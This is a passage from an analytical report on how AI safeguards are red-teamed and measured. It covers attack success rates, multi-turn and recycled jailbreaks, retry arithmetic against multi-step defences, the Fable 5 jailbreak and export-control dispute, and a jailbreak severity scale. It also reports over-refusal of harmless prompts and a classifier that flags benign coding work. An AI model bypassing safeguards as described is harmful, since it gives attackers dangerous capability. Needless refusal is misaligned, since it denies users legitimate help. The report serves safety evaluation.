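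A trial could more easily contradict a developer that had rated its model below the threshold. If novices who used only that model did five times as well as the internet group, the developer would have to either change the rating or explain why this was not meaningful help.

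## Red-team tests of safeguards on released models

Active Site and Anthropic ran their uplift trials with safeguards off, so the results describe what a model could do for someone who had already bypassed them. Red-team tests measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass. A tester sends a model prohibited requests, usually disguised, and reports the share that succeed, known as the attack success rate.

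### What goes into an attack success rate

Testers calculate an attack's success rate by dividing successes by attempts. To do this, they need a set of requests that the model should refuse, a limit on the attacker's effort, and a grader (a person or another model) that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Changing the requests, the limit or the grader can change the rate substantially even if the model stays the same.

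GPT-5.5's test results depended heavily on the requests and the grading rule. OpenAI reports that the model, without its monitoring system, responded safely to 95.8 percent of the severe biology requests in its own test and 92.6 percent of the dual-use ones, which concern research that could serve either medicine or weapons. SecureBio, using its own prompts, found that GPT-5.5 refused 67.2 percent. Both results could be right, since OpenAI and SecureBio differ on what a model should refuse.

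Attack success rates also depend on whether testers count attacks or conversations, which is easy to overlook. In a test of 15 models, the networking company Cisco counted 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16 percent of the time. If the attacks were independent, the share of conversations with at least one success would be 1 − 0.8884^4.8, or about 43 percent. They probably aren't, so the true share is likely to be lower, but counting conversations could still have produced a much higher rate from the same data.

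The rate also depends on which safeguards are running. With blocking off, the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6 percent. OpenAI first recorded 10 percent for this jailbreak in tests with blocking on, then zero in such tests after its fixes.

### A recycled jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

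Some of the highest published jailbreak success rates come from FAR.AI, a research non-profit. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, through the developer's own API. Their requests covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in each domain.

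None of the three jailbreaks tested required much skill. The slowest took an attacker about two and a half hours. The quickest took 15 minutes, because someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

FAR.AI published the success rates and the time each attack took, but not the number of requests or the grading rule. A reader can't tell whether 98 percent means 49 successes out of 50 or 490 out of 500. The recycled jailbreak is public, so other testers could check it. The post doesn't advertise a security product.

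SecureBio's results cast doubt on the reassuring half of the finding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused fewer than 30 percent of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts, which SecureBio also sent without a jailbreak. FAR.AI's requests may have been more blatant, since SecureBio varied its wording so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. If that explains the difference, many people who wanted dangerous information from DeepSeek-V4-Pro wouldn't have needed a jailbreak.

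Struppek and colleagues' test is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but the researchers don't compare their results with any commitment by the company. To show that DeepSeek broke a commitment, a critic would need a company policy that was in force in May 2026 and set a standard for safeguards. A 15-minute jailbreak that anyone could copy would clearly fail a standard like Anthropic's old one, which required safeguards to withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

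### Cisco's test of 15 models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported Cisco's results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and Cisco also attacked each one in longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to its replies. In conversations, success rates ranged from 7.89 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Several models that looked safe on single prompts did much worse in conversation:

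| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Persistence probably explains much of the difference between the columns, but the two tests must also have differed in their requests or their methods of attack. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower in conversations, even though extra turns shouldn't hurt an attacker, who could always stop after the first.

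Turning on Grok's reasoning affected the rate about as much as the choice of developer did. The 88.30 percent rate was for the version that answers without reasoning first. With reasoning on, the rate fell by 44.83 points, to about 43 percent. The non-reasoning version was the default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

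Cisco tested the bare models, without the filters that developers add to their products, and Conley and Chang say the results don't describe those products. A 24.68 percent success rate against GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI, whose claims are about all its safeguards working together. Chang told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the bare model limits how safe any product can be. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second seems too pessimistic, given that OpenAI's filters eventually stopped the best jailbreak from the company's own search.

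The requests also covered much more than catastrophic harm. With single prompts, models failed most on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put the 88 percent figure in a headline about bioweapons, but the article's range of 8 to 88 percent matches the results of the broad test. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. That finding is more relevant to the developers' safety frameworks, but the article doesn't give a success rate for those requests or describe how useful the answers were.

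Cisco published its sample sizes, margins of error and results by type of attack, which is far more than most commercial testers publish. It didn't cite an outside team that had repeated the test. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it benefits from finding that models need extra protection. That is a reason to want the test repeated, but not to dismiss the results. The test averaged fewer than 100 conversations per model, so small differences in rank don't mean much.

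### BioTIER and refusals without an attack

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures whether a model refuses when a user just asks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. A model should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone because they concern catastrophic harm. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio would allow for verified scientists but not for the general public. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them.

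SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A jury of three smaller models judged whether each response contained the information the user had asked for. A response with warnings still counted as an answer, while one that gave only general background counted as a refusal. The jury did not check accuracy, so a model that gave confident but wrong instructions would score as badly as one that gave correct instructions.

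Models refused between 5.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 dangerous prompts. Eight Claude models refused more than 90 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1 percent, which *BioTIER* attributes to Anthropic reserving its ASL-3 protections for its most capable models. Among models with published weights, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 percent.

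The strictest models were also less useful for harmless requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts, mostly ones close to a dangerous subject, whereas most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent. Over 40 percent of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered were on a single topic, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

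BioTIER measures agreement with SecureBio's policy, so a low score doesn't show that a developer's safeguards failed. The developer may have decided to allow some of the dual-use requests. To use a score as evidence against a developer, a critic would have to show that the model answered questions its developer had said it would block. Scores also change when developers change their filters.

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the non-profit SecureBio, argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive models are free to download. The benchmark partly supports this. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone whom Claude refuses can therefore easily get an answer from another model, but BioTIER can't show whether that answer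 would be as good. SecureBio plans to add quality scores and tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

Developers and verified researchers can get the prompts on request and repeat the test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer ran all 542 prompts on Beam. That shows the benchmark can be used outside SecureBio, but it doesn't check the scores for the other 52 models.

### AIM Intelligence's 30 minutes

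AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, made a more dramatic claim with much less evidence. In its press release *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), it said it had bypassed the safeguards within half an hour of the model's release on 6 February and obtained detailed instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. It also claimed its method worked on several sensitive topics.

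Anthropic was still following version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If true, the claim that a 30-minute jailbreak produced accurate answers to many weapons questions would have been strong evidence that Opus 4.6 fell short of that policy.

But AIM Intelligence did not publish its requests, success rate or transcripts in the release, and it cited no outside expert who had checked the answers. It may have had good reason to withhold the transcripts, but publishing the number of attempts would not have helped anyone build a weapon. Without that number, a few successes would prove little. Opus 4.6 answered about 6 percent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts without any attack, so a tester who tries enough questions should expect to get some answers.

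The company sells automated red-teaming and guardrails, which customers alarmed by the announcement might want to buy. It also lists OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, among its partners and clients. These interests don't make the claim false, and half an hour isn't an implausible time, but the claim as published still needs independent investigation.

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which has no product to sell, also bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms to get plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Their result makes it more believable that safeguards on released models can fail, but it can't confirm AIM Intelligence's 30-minute figure.

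### How long experts need

UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models are better documented. According to The Decoder, the six-hour universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including those that required the model to work through many steps by itself.

The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of GPT-5.6 testing. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. This evidence is unusually good because OpenAI published it in its own system card, despite having an incentive to present its safeguards favourably.

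An ordinary attacker would probably need more time than the institute's staff did, because OpenAI gave the staff inside information about its safeguards, including the exact wording of its policies.

FAR.AI's quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes, while the institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5, or 24 times as long. This ratio is rough because the tests covered different requests. But FAR.AI was imitating low-skill attackers and the institute's testers were experts, which suggests that the real gap between the two developers' safeguards is wider.

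The time needed to jailbreak a model is often more informative than the success rate. A tester who eventually finds a universal jailbreak for every model will report a rate near 100 percent for all of them, even if safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that could both be jailbroken, but one took 40 times as much expert effort as the other for certain kinds of request.

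### Why a ten-step task is harder than one answer

Most of these rates describe a single answer or a short exchange, while OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop long projects. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps and a jailbreak works at each step 90 percent of the time. The chance of getting through all ten without a failure is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So an attack with a 90 percent success rate completes the task only about a third of the time. Now let the attacker retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, and the chance of finishing is

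0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

One retry per step removes almost all the protection that the ten steps provided. The attacker would finish a 100-step task about 3 times in 100,000 without retries, 37 percent of the time with one retry per step, and 90 percent of the time with two.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a blocked attempt has no consequences for the attacker. Account bans would make the second assumption false. If OpenAI banned the attacker after 10 percent of blocked attempts, and the attacker could otherwise retry without limit, they would still finish about 89 percent of ten-step tasks but only 33 percent of 100-step tasks. Bans are therefore much better at stopping long tasks than short ones, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

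A jailbreak's breadth matters because it determines how often the attacker has to find a new one. If each narrow jailbreak takes 45 minutes to find and works for only one step, a 100-step task requires 75 hours of searching. If a universal jailbreak takes 45 minutes to find, the attacker spends only 45 minutes searching, however long the task is.

OpenAI argues that when each turn requires its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker "increases exponentially". In this example it rises only in proportion to the number of steps, since 100 steps at 45 minutes each take 75 hours. It would rise exponentially if one failure sent the attacker back to the beginning. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, an attacker would then need about three runs on average to finish ten steps in a row, and about 38,000 to finish 100. How fast the effort grows therefore depends largely on whether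 an attacker whose request is blocked can save their work and continue in a new conversation.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-5.6 anyway

OpenAI knew about the institute's jailbreaks when it released GPT-5.6 to the public. It argued mainly that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that it had put barriers along the whole chain. Someone who got past the model's training would still face the classifiers, and someone who got past those might lose their account. For biology, OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it expects frequent refusals and bans to wear them down.

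This is a reasonable answer to a narrow jailbreak but a weaker one to UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, which got past several barriers at once and kept working through long tasks. Bans were still a possible obstacle, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure in the system card for how quickly it suspends an attacker's account.

OpenAI also pointed to its work on fixing the jailbreaks the institute had reported. Such fixes are useful, especially against people who copy attacks from social media, as the DeepSeek case shows. But since the institute expected more jailbreaks to be found, the fixes were unlikely to stop a team that could develop its own attacks.

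OpenAI's remaining argument was that broad access to GPT-5.6 should help defenders more than attackers, at least for now, because it considers the model better at finding and fixing software weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. It may be right, but an argument that the release was worth the risk does not show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI had also determined.

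That determination depends on how much work a jailbreak takes, and the institute's experts often needed only hours. If they were that fast mostly because they had inside information, OpenAI could still be right that an ordinary attacker would need much longer. Independent testers could check this by giving a similarly skilled team the released product and ordinary accounts, with no view of the classifiers, and then reporting how long the team took and how many accounts OpenAI banned.

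## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July although UK AISI had kept finding universal jailbreaks for it. Four weeks earlier, every Anthropic customer had lost access to the company's newest models because of a much narrower finding.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for protecting important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that block risky cybersecurity and biology requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

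The underlying model was good enough at hacking for those classifiers to matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in its software. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk but considered the scores high enough to justify extra safeguards.

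### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic's most prominent claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. ITPro quotes the company as saying that a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, had produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, and that external red-teaming organisations had also failed to find one.

In the system card, Anthropic said its cyber safeguards were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. It also concluded that Fable gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers had consistently been triggered in cyber tests, switching the work to Opus. On a benchmark of browser exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so Fable, the stronger model, could do some work before the switch.

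UK AISI had got further than these claims might suggest. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Anthropic's system card disclosed a jailbreak developed by the institute. The institute got it working for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agentic work within days. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the jailbreak unblocked. Anthropic's claim could still be true if this jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, but the industry has no agreed line between narrow and universal jailbreaks.

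### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

Shortly after the launch, a red-teamer known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

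Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a real jailbreak. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable and the rest contained general, already public information. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got the model past its own refusals but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The company also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous material from Fable.

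Anthropic was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. It trains its models to decline dangerous requests and counts that training as one of Fable's defences, so a person who overcomes a refusal has bypassed a safeguard in the ordinary sense. By the end of June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards and described those reported so far as minor. Anthropic's stronger argument against Pliny is that the answers were of little use to an attacker. But SecurityWeek quotes no outside expert who had assessed them, so readers have only Pliny's and Anthropic's conflicting claims.

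### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also makes competing models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic about them.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how it had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that on a call at 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models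 but didn't explain the threat.

At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

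Much of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source software with publicly known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers got past the refusal, obtained fixes for the flaws and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the fixes.

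Anthropic later disclosed a more serious result. Besides identifying a number of vulnerabilities, Fable had in one case written code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the directive, had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Moussouris doesn't mention a finished exploit in her post either, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she did say that the test scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack is possible.

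### Does the finding contradict Anthropic?

Amazon's result doesn't refute the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because the researchers got help only with a few flaws in code they had supplied. As Kahn points out, the technique Moussouris described did not give access to the model's most powerful ability, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack by itself.

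The result is harder to reconcile with "extremely difficult". The researchers had a working technique within about two days of the launch, and Anthropic officials, intending to reassure the administration, told it that the technique was relatively simple. If the technique was both simple and a real bypass, at least part of the safeguards was easy to break.

Moussouris avoids this problem by denying that it was a bypass. She argues that defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and that Fable was helping them do this. She seems right about the fixes. After the model returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable's classifiers should block, and it classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. But it classes developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic expects to block. The one exploit demonstration appears to belong to that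 category, even if the exploit was trivial.

Anthropic claimed that Fable gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 because, according to the system card, the classifiers would route cyber work to Opus. In Amazon's test, the classifiers let Fable do some of that work. The claim may well still be true, but it now depends on whether Opus could have done the same work.

### The comparison with weaker models

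Anthropic re-ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Its main rebuttal was that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models on the single exploit demonstration and reported that all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which was probably the weakest.

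If the comparison is accurate, those particular answers gave an attacker nothing that another model wouldn't have provided. The comparison is also fairer than AISLE's test with the Mythos vulnerabilities, because Fable was also given the faulty code and did not have to search for it.

Still, Anthropic ran the comparison on its own behalf, and its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the amount of help each model received. With enough attempts, even a model that rarely succeeds "could" reproduce an exploit. Some models might also have learned about the publicly known flaws from descriptions in their training data.

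A bigger weakness is that the tasks were easy. If eight models can all write the same exploit, the task can't show whether Fable would outperform the others on a harder one. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" may be true, but the technique might still expose them on harder tasks. A better test would use the same technique on software whose flaws Mythos can find and weaker models can't. If the classifiers blocked Fable there, Anthropic's case would be strong. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

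Because the tasks were easy, the comparison is also weak evidence that Anthropic oversold its Mythos-class models, although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* took it as support for that view. On the harder Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the models differ a great deal on difficult tasks.

### Who checked Anthropic's account

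Moussouris comes closest to being an independent reader of the Amazon report. She believes she was the only outside expert to have read it when she wrote her first post. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has helped negotiate international export controls on hacking software. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she doesn't say that she re-ran any of the tests. She mainly offers an expert opinion on what the researchers did, and she had strong views on export controls long before this case.

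About 100 security professionals, including employees of Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories said other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings. Many signatories use such models every day, so their view of what is generally available deserves some weight. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter can't confirm Anthropic's comparison.

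The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was better placed to check. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the government's view, and it concerns the safeguards in general, not the comparison with weaker models. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's decision to restrict the model.

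Amazon has disclosed little. It told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon had a reason not to raise a false alarm because it has invested in Anthropic, although its own models compete with Claude.

The administration seems to have been less concerned with the bugs than with the model behind the filter. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, even a small gap in the filter matters because it might expose the model's more dangerous capabilities, whether or not Haiku can write the same exploit. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated when the company could have fixed it or paused access.

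This is a reasonable worry, but the administration offered little public evidence for it. Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", a phrase that describes the source but not what it found. Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an unnamed official's claim that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns drove the decision.

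The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users around the world the next day. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He didn't say in that statement whether the original concern had been justified. On 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity of the jailbreak contested.

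### The safety margin

Anthropic says the safeguards could fail without much harm because its classifiers block some requests that are probably fine as well as dangerous ones. If the boundary for blocking sat exactly where requests become dangerous, every small mistake would let a dangerous one through. Anthropic calls the extra band of blocked requests the safety margin, and it made Fable's wider than that of any earlier model.

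A jailbreak can get past the classifier without giving access to anything Anthropic badly wants to protect. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and says every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was minor. It classes harmful narrow jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks as more serious.

The idea of a safety margin is sound, and it explains how a safeguard can fail on requests within the margin while still blocking the dangerous ones. It gives a reason to expect that the dangerous requests stayed blocked, but someone still has to show that they did. Amazon's finding can't show this because its tasks were mild. Anthropic also decides where the margin ends, and its detailed list came out after the dispute, so a tester in June could not have used it to work out whether a result lay inside the margin.

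### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

With a 99 percent block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent, although Anthropic's other monitoring might catch that person first. The filter blocks only requests it detects, and does not remove the model's ability to answer them. The 99 percent figure also covers only one known technique, and as Tom's Hardware points out, a classifier tuned to that technique does nothing about those that nobody has found yet.

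The fix also made Fable less useful. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Even a low rate would affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. If 100 of every million coding requests came from attackers, a classifier that caught 99 percent of those and flagged 1 percent of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

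In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says this is what she had warned about, since coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She argues that few of the organisations that most need help will ever qualify for Mythos, and that the rest will have to use a weaker model whenever the filter is triggered. She may overstate the damage, because the weaker model, Opus 4.8, is still capable. But by Anthropic's account, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The company therefore accepted more false alarms to block something it considered harmless, probably because it could not have brought Fable back otherwise.

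### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable returned, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

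A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The total gives a provisional level, which the grader can raise but not lower. The grader might raise it because a single output is very damaging, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon. If the capability gain is zero, Anthropic assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes.

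Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The grader would then go on to the other axes and arrive at a higher level. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the scoring ends at CJS-0.

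Anthropic's published comparison would put the Amazon finding at CJS-0 as well:

| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if other models can do the same work |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several flaws, but one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | A simple technique, followed by manual steps |
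| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Very easily, once the press had described it |

The last row would count heavily against Fable if the grader reached it. The result makes sense if the technique can't produce anything valuable, because then it hardly matters how many people can use it. But the capability gain of zero is based on the handful of tasks in Amazon's report. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos can find, the gain would be above zero and all the other axes would count. A grader who scores only the examples a researcher submitted could therefore badly underrate a jailbreak.

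### Objections to the scale

One objection to the scale is that developers would grade jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic proposes to use the grades to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, and a low grade means less work and less embarrassment. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable, but Anthropic reviews the submissions. The rule against lowering a provisional level is only a partial safeguard, because the same grader chooses the scores that determine that level.

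CNAS had suggested a different arrangement a few days before Fable returned. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people could use it. These criteria overlap a good deal with Anthropic's. The proposal differs more usefully in that the government would do the grading and would have to try variants, which might have shown whether Amazon's technique worked on harder targets. The events of June also suggest a risk, since a government can act on thin evidence or for political reasons.

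Another objection is that Anthropic's baseline moves. Whenever a rival releases a stronger model with weaker filters, jailbreaking Claude adds less to what attackers can already do, so the jailbreak may be rated less severe even though Claude is no safer. If every developer measured its jailbreaks against what the others' models already allow, all of them could report low severity while attackers' tools kept improving.

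Anthropic could fairly reply that blocking help that is available elsewhere achieves little and burdens defenders. That argument is convincing for Log4Shell, which any scanner finds, and for models whose weights are public and can't be recalled. It is less convincing when the baseline is another company's hosted model, because that company could still tighten its filters. OpenAI's framework requires it to announce any cut in safeguards that it makes because a rival's are weaker. The draft scale has no such requirement, so a jailbreak's grade could fall without anyone outside the developer noticing. Publishing a dated list of the models and tools used for each comparison would help.

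### What Anthropic changed later

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get similar help from Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the new safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, although the company again chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at hacking. Allowing all users to search for vulnerabilities fits Anthropic's argument that finding ordinary flaws was never the danger.

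Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks also changed. In June, the company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, it said that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means the same as in the draft scale, the newer claim does not rule out jailbreaks up to CJS-3, the level Anthropic calls high. In late November, Anthropic's page on the scale still described it as an early draft.

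## Transcripts published by journalists and scientists

Newspapers and broadcasters also report on chatbots' dangerous answers, but more carefully than Pliny did with the Fable 5 screenshots. A scientist or reporter gets a chatbot to give a dangerous answer and keeps the transcript. The reporter shows it to the company for comment, often asks outside experts about it, and publishes a description that leaves out the dangerous details. Readers usually learn about only a few conversations, chosen by the scientist or reporter.

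### The New York Times investigation

In April 2026, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations scientists shared with the newspaper. The scientists belong to a small group of experts AI companies have enlisted to look for catastrophic risks in their products.

A company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release. He said that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot's responses described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it. Relman would not name the chatbot, citing a confidentiality agreement. The company added some safeguards after his testing, but he considered them insufficient. The public may therefore never have had access to the version he tested, and outsiders can't check what the company changed.

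The other conversations seem to come from products that anyone could use. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied transcripts in which OpenAI's ChatGPT discussed dispersing material from the air, Google's Gemini ranked threats to livestock, and Anthropic's Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin meant for rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily. An anonymous scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports, for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He said the 8,000-word answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

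Reporters at the newspaper also tested two chatbots. They used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus that Esvelt had used in a 2023 demonstration for the White House. Claude refused their questions about a crop disease but offered them an older model, which answered. These attempts make it harder to argue that only a specialist could get such answers, although the reporters had learned what to ask about from specialists.

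The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Esvelt has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, and has warned for years about the dangers of synthetic biology. These interests could influence which conversations the public hears about, though they don't change what the chatbots wrote.

### The companies' replies

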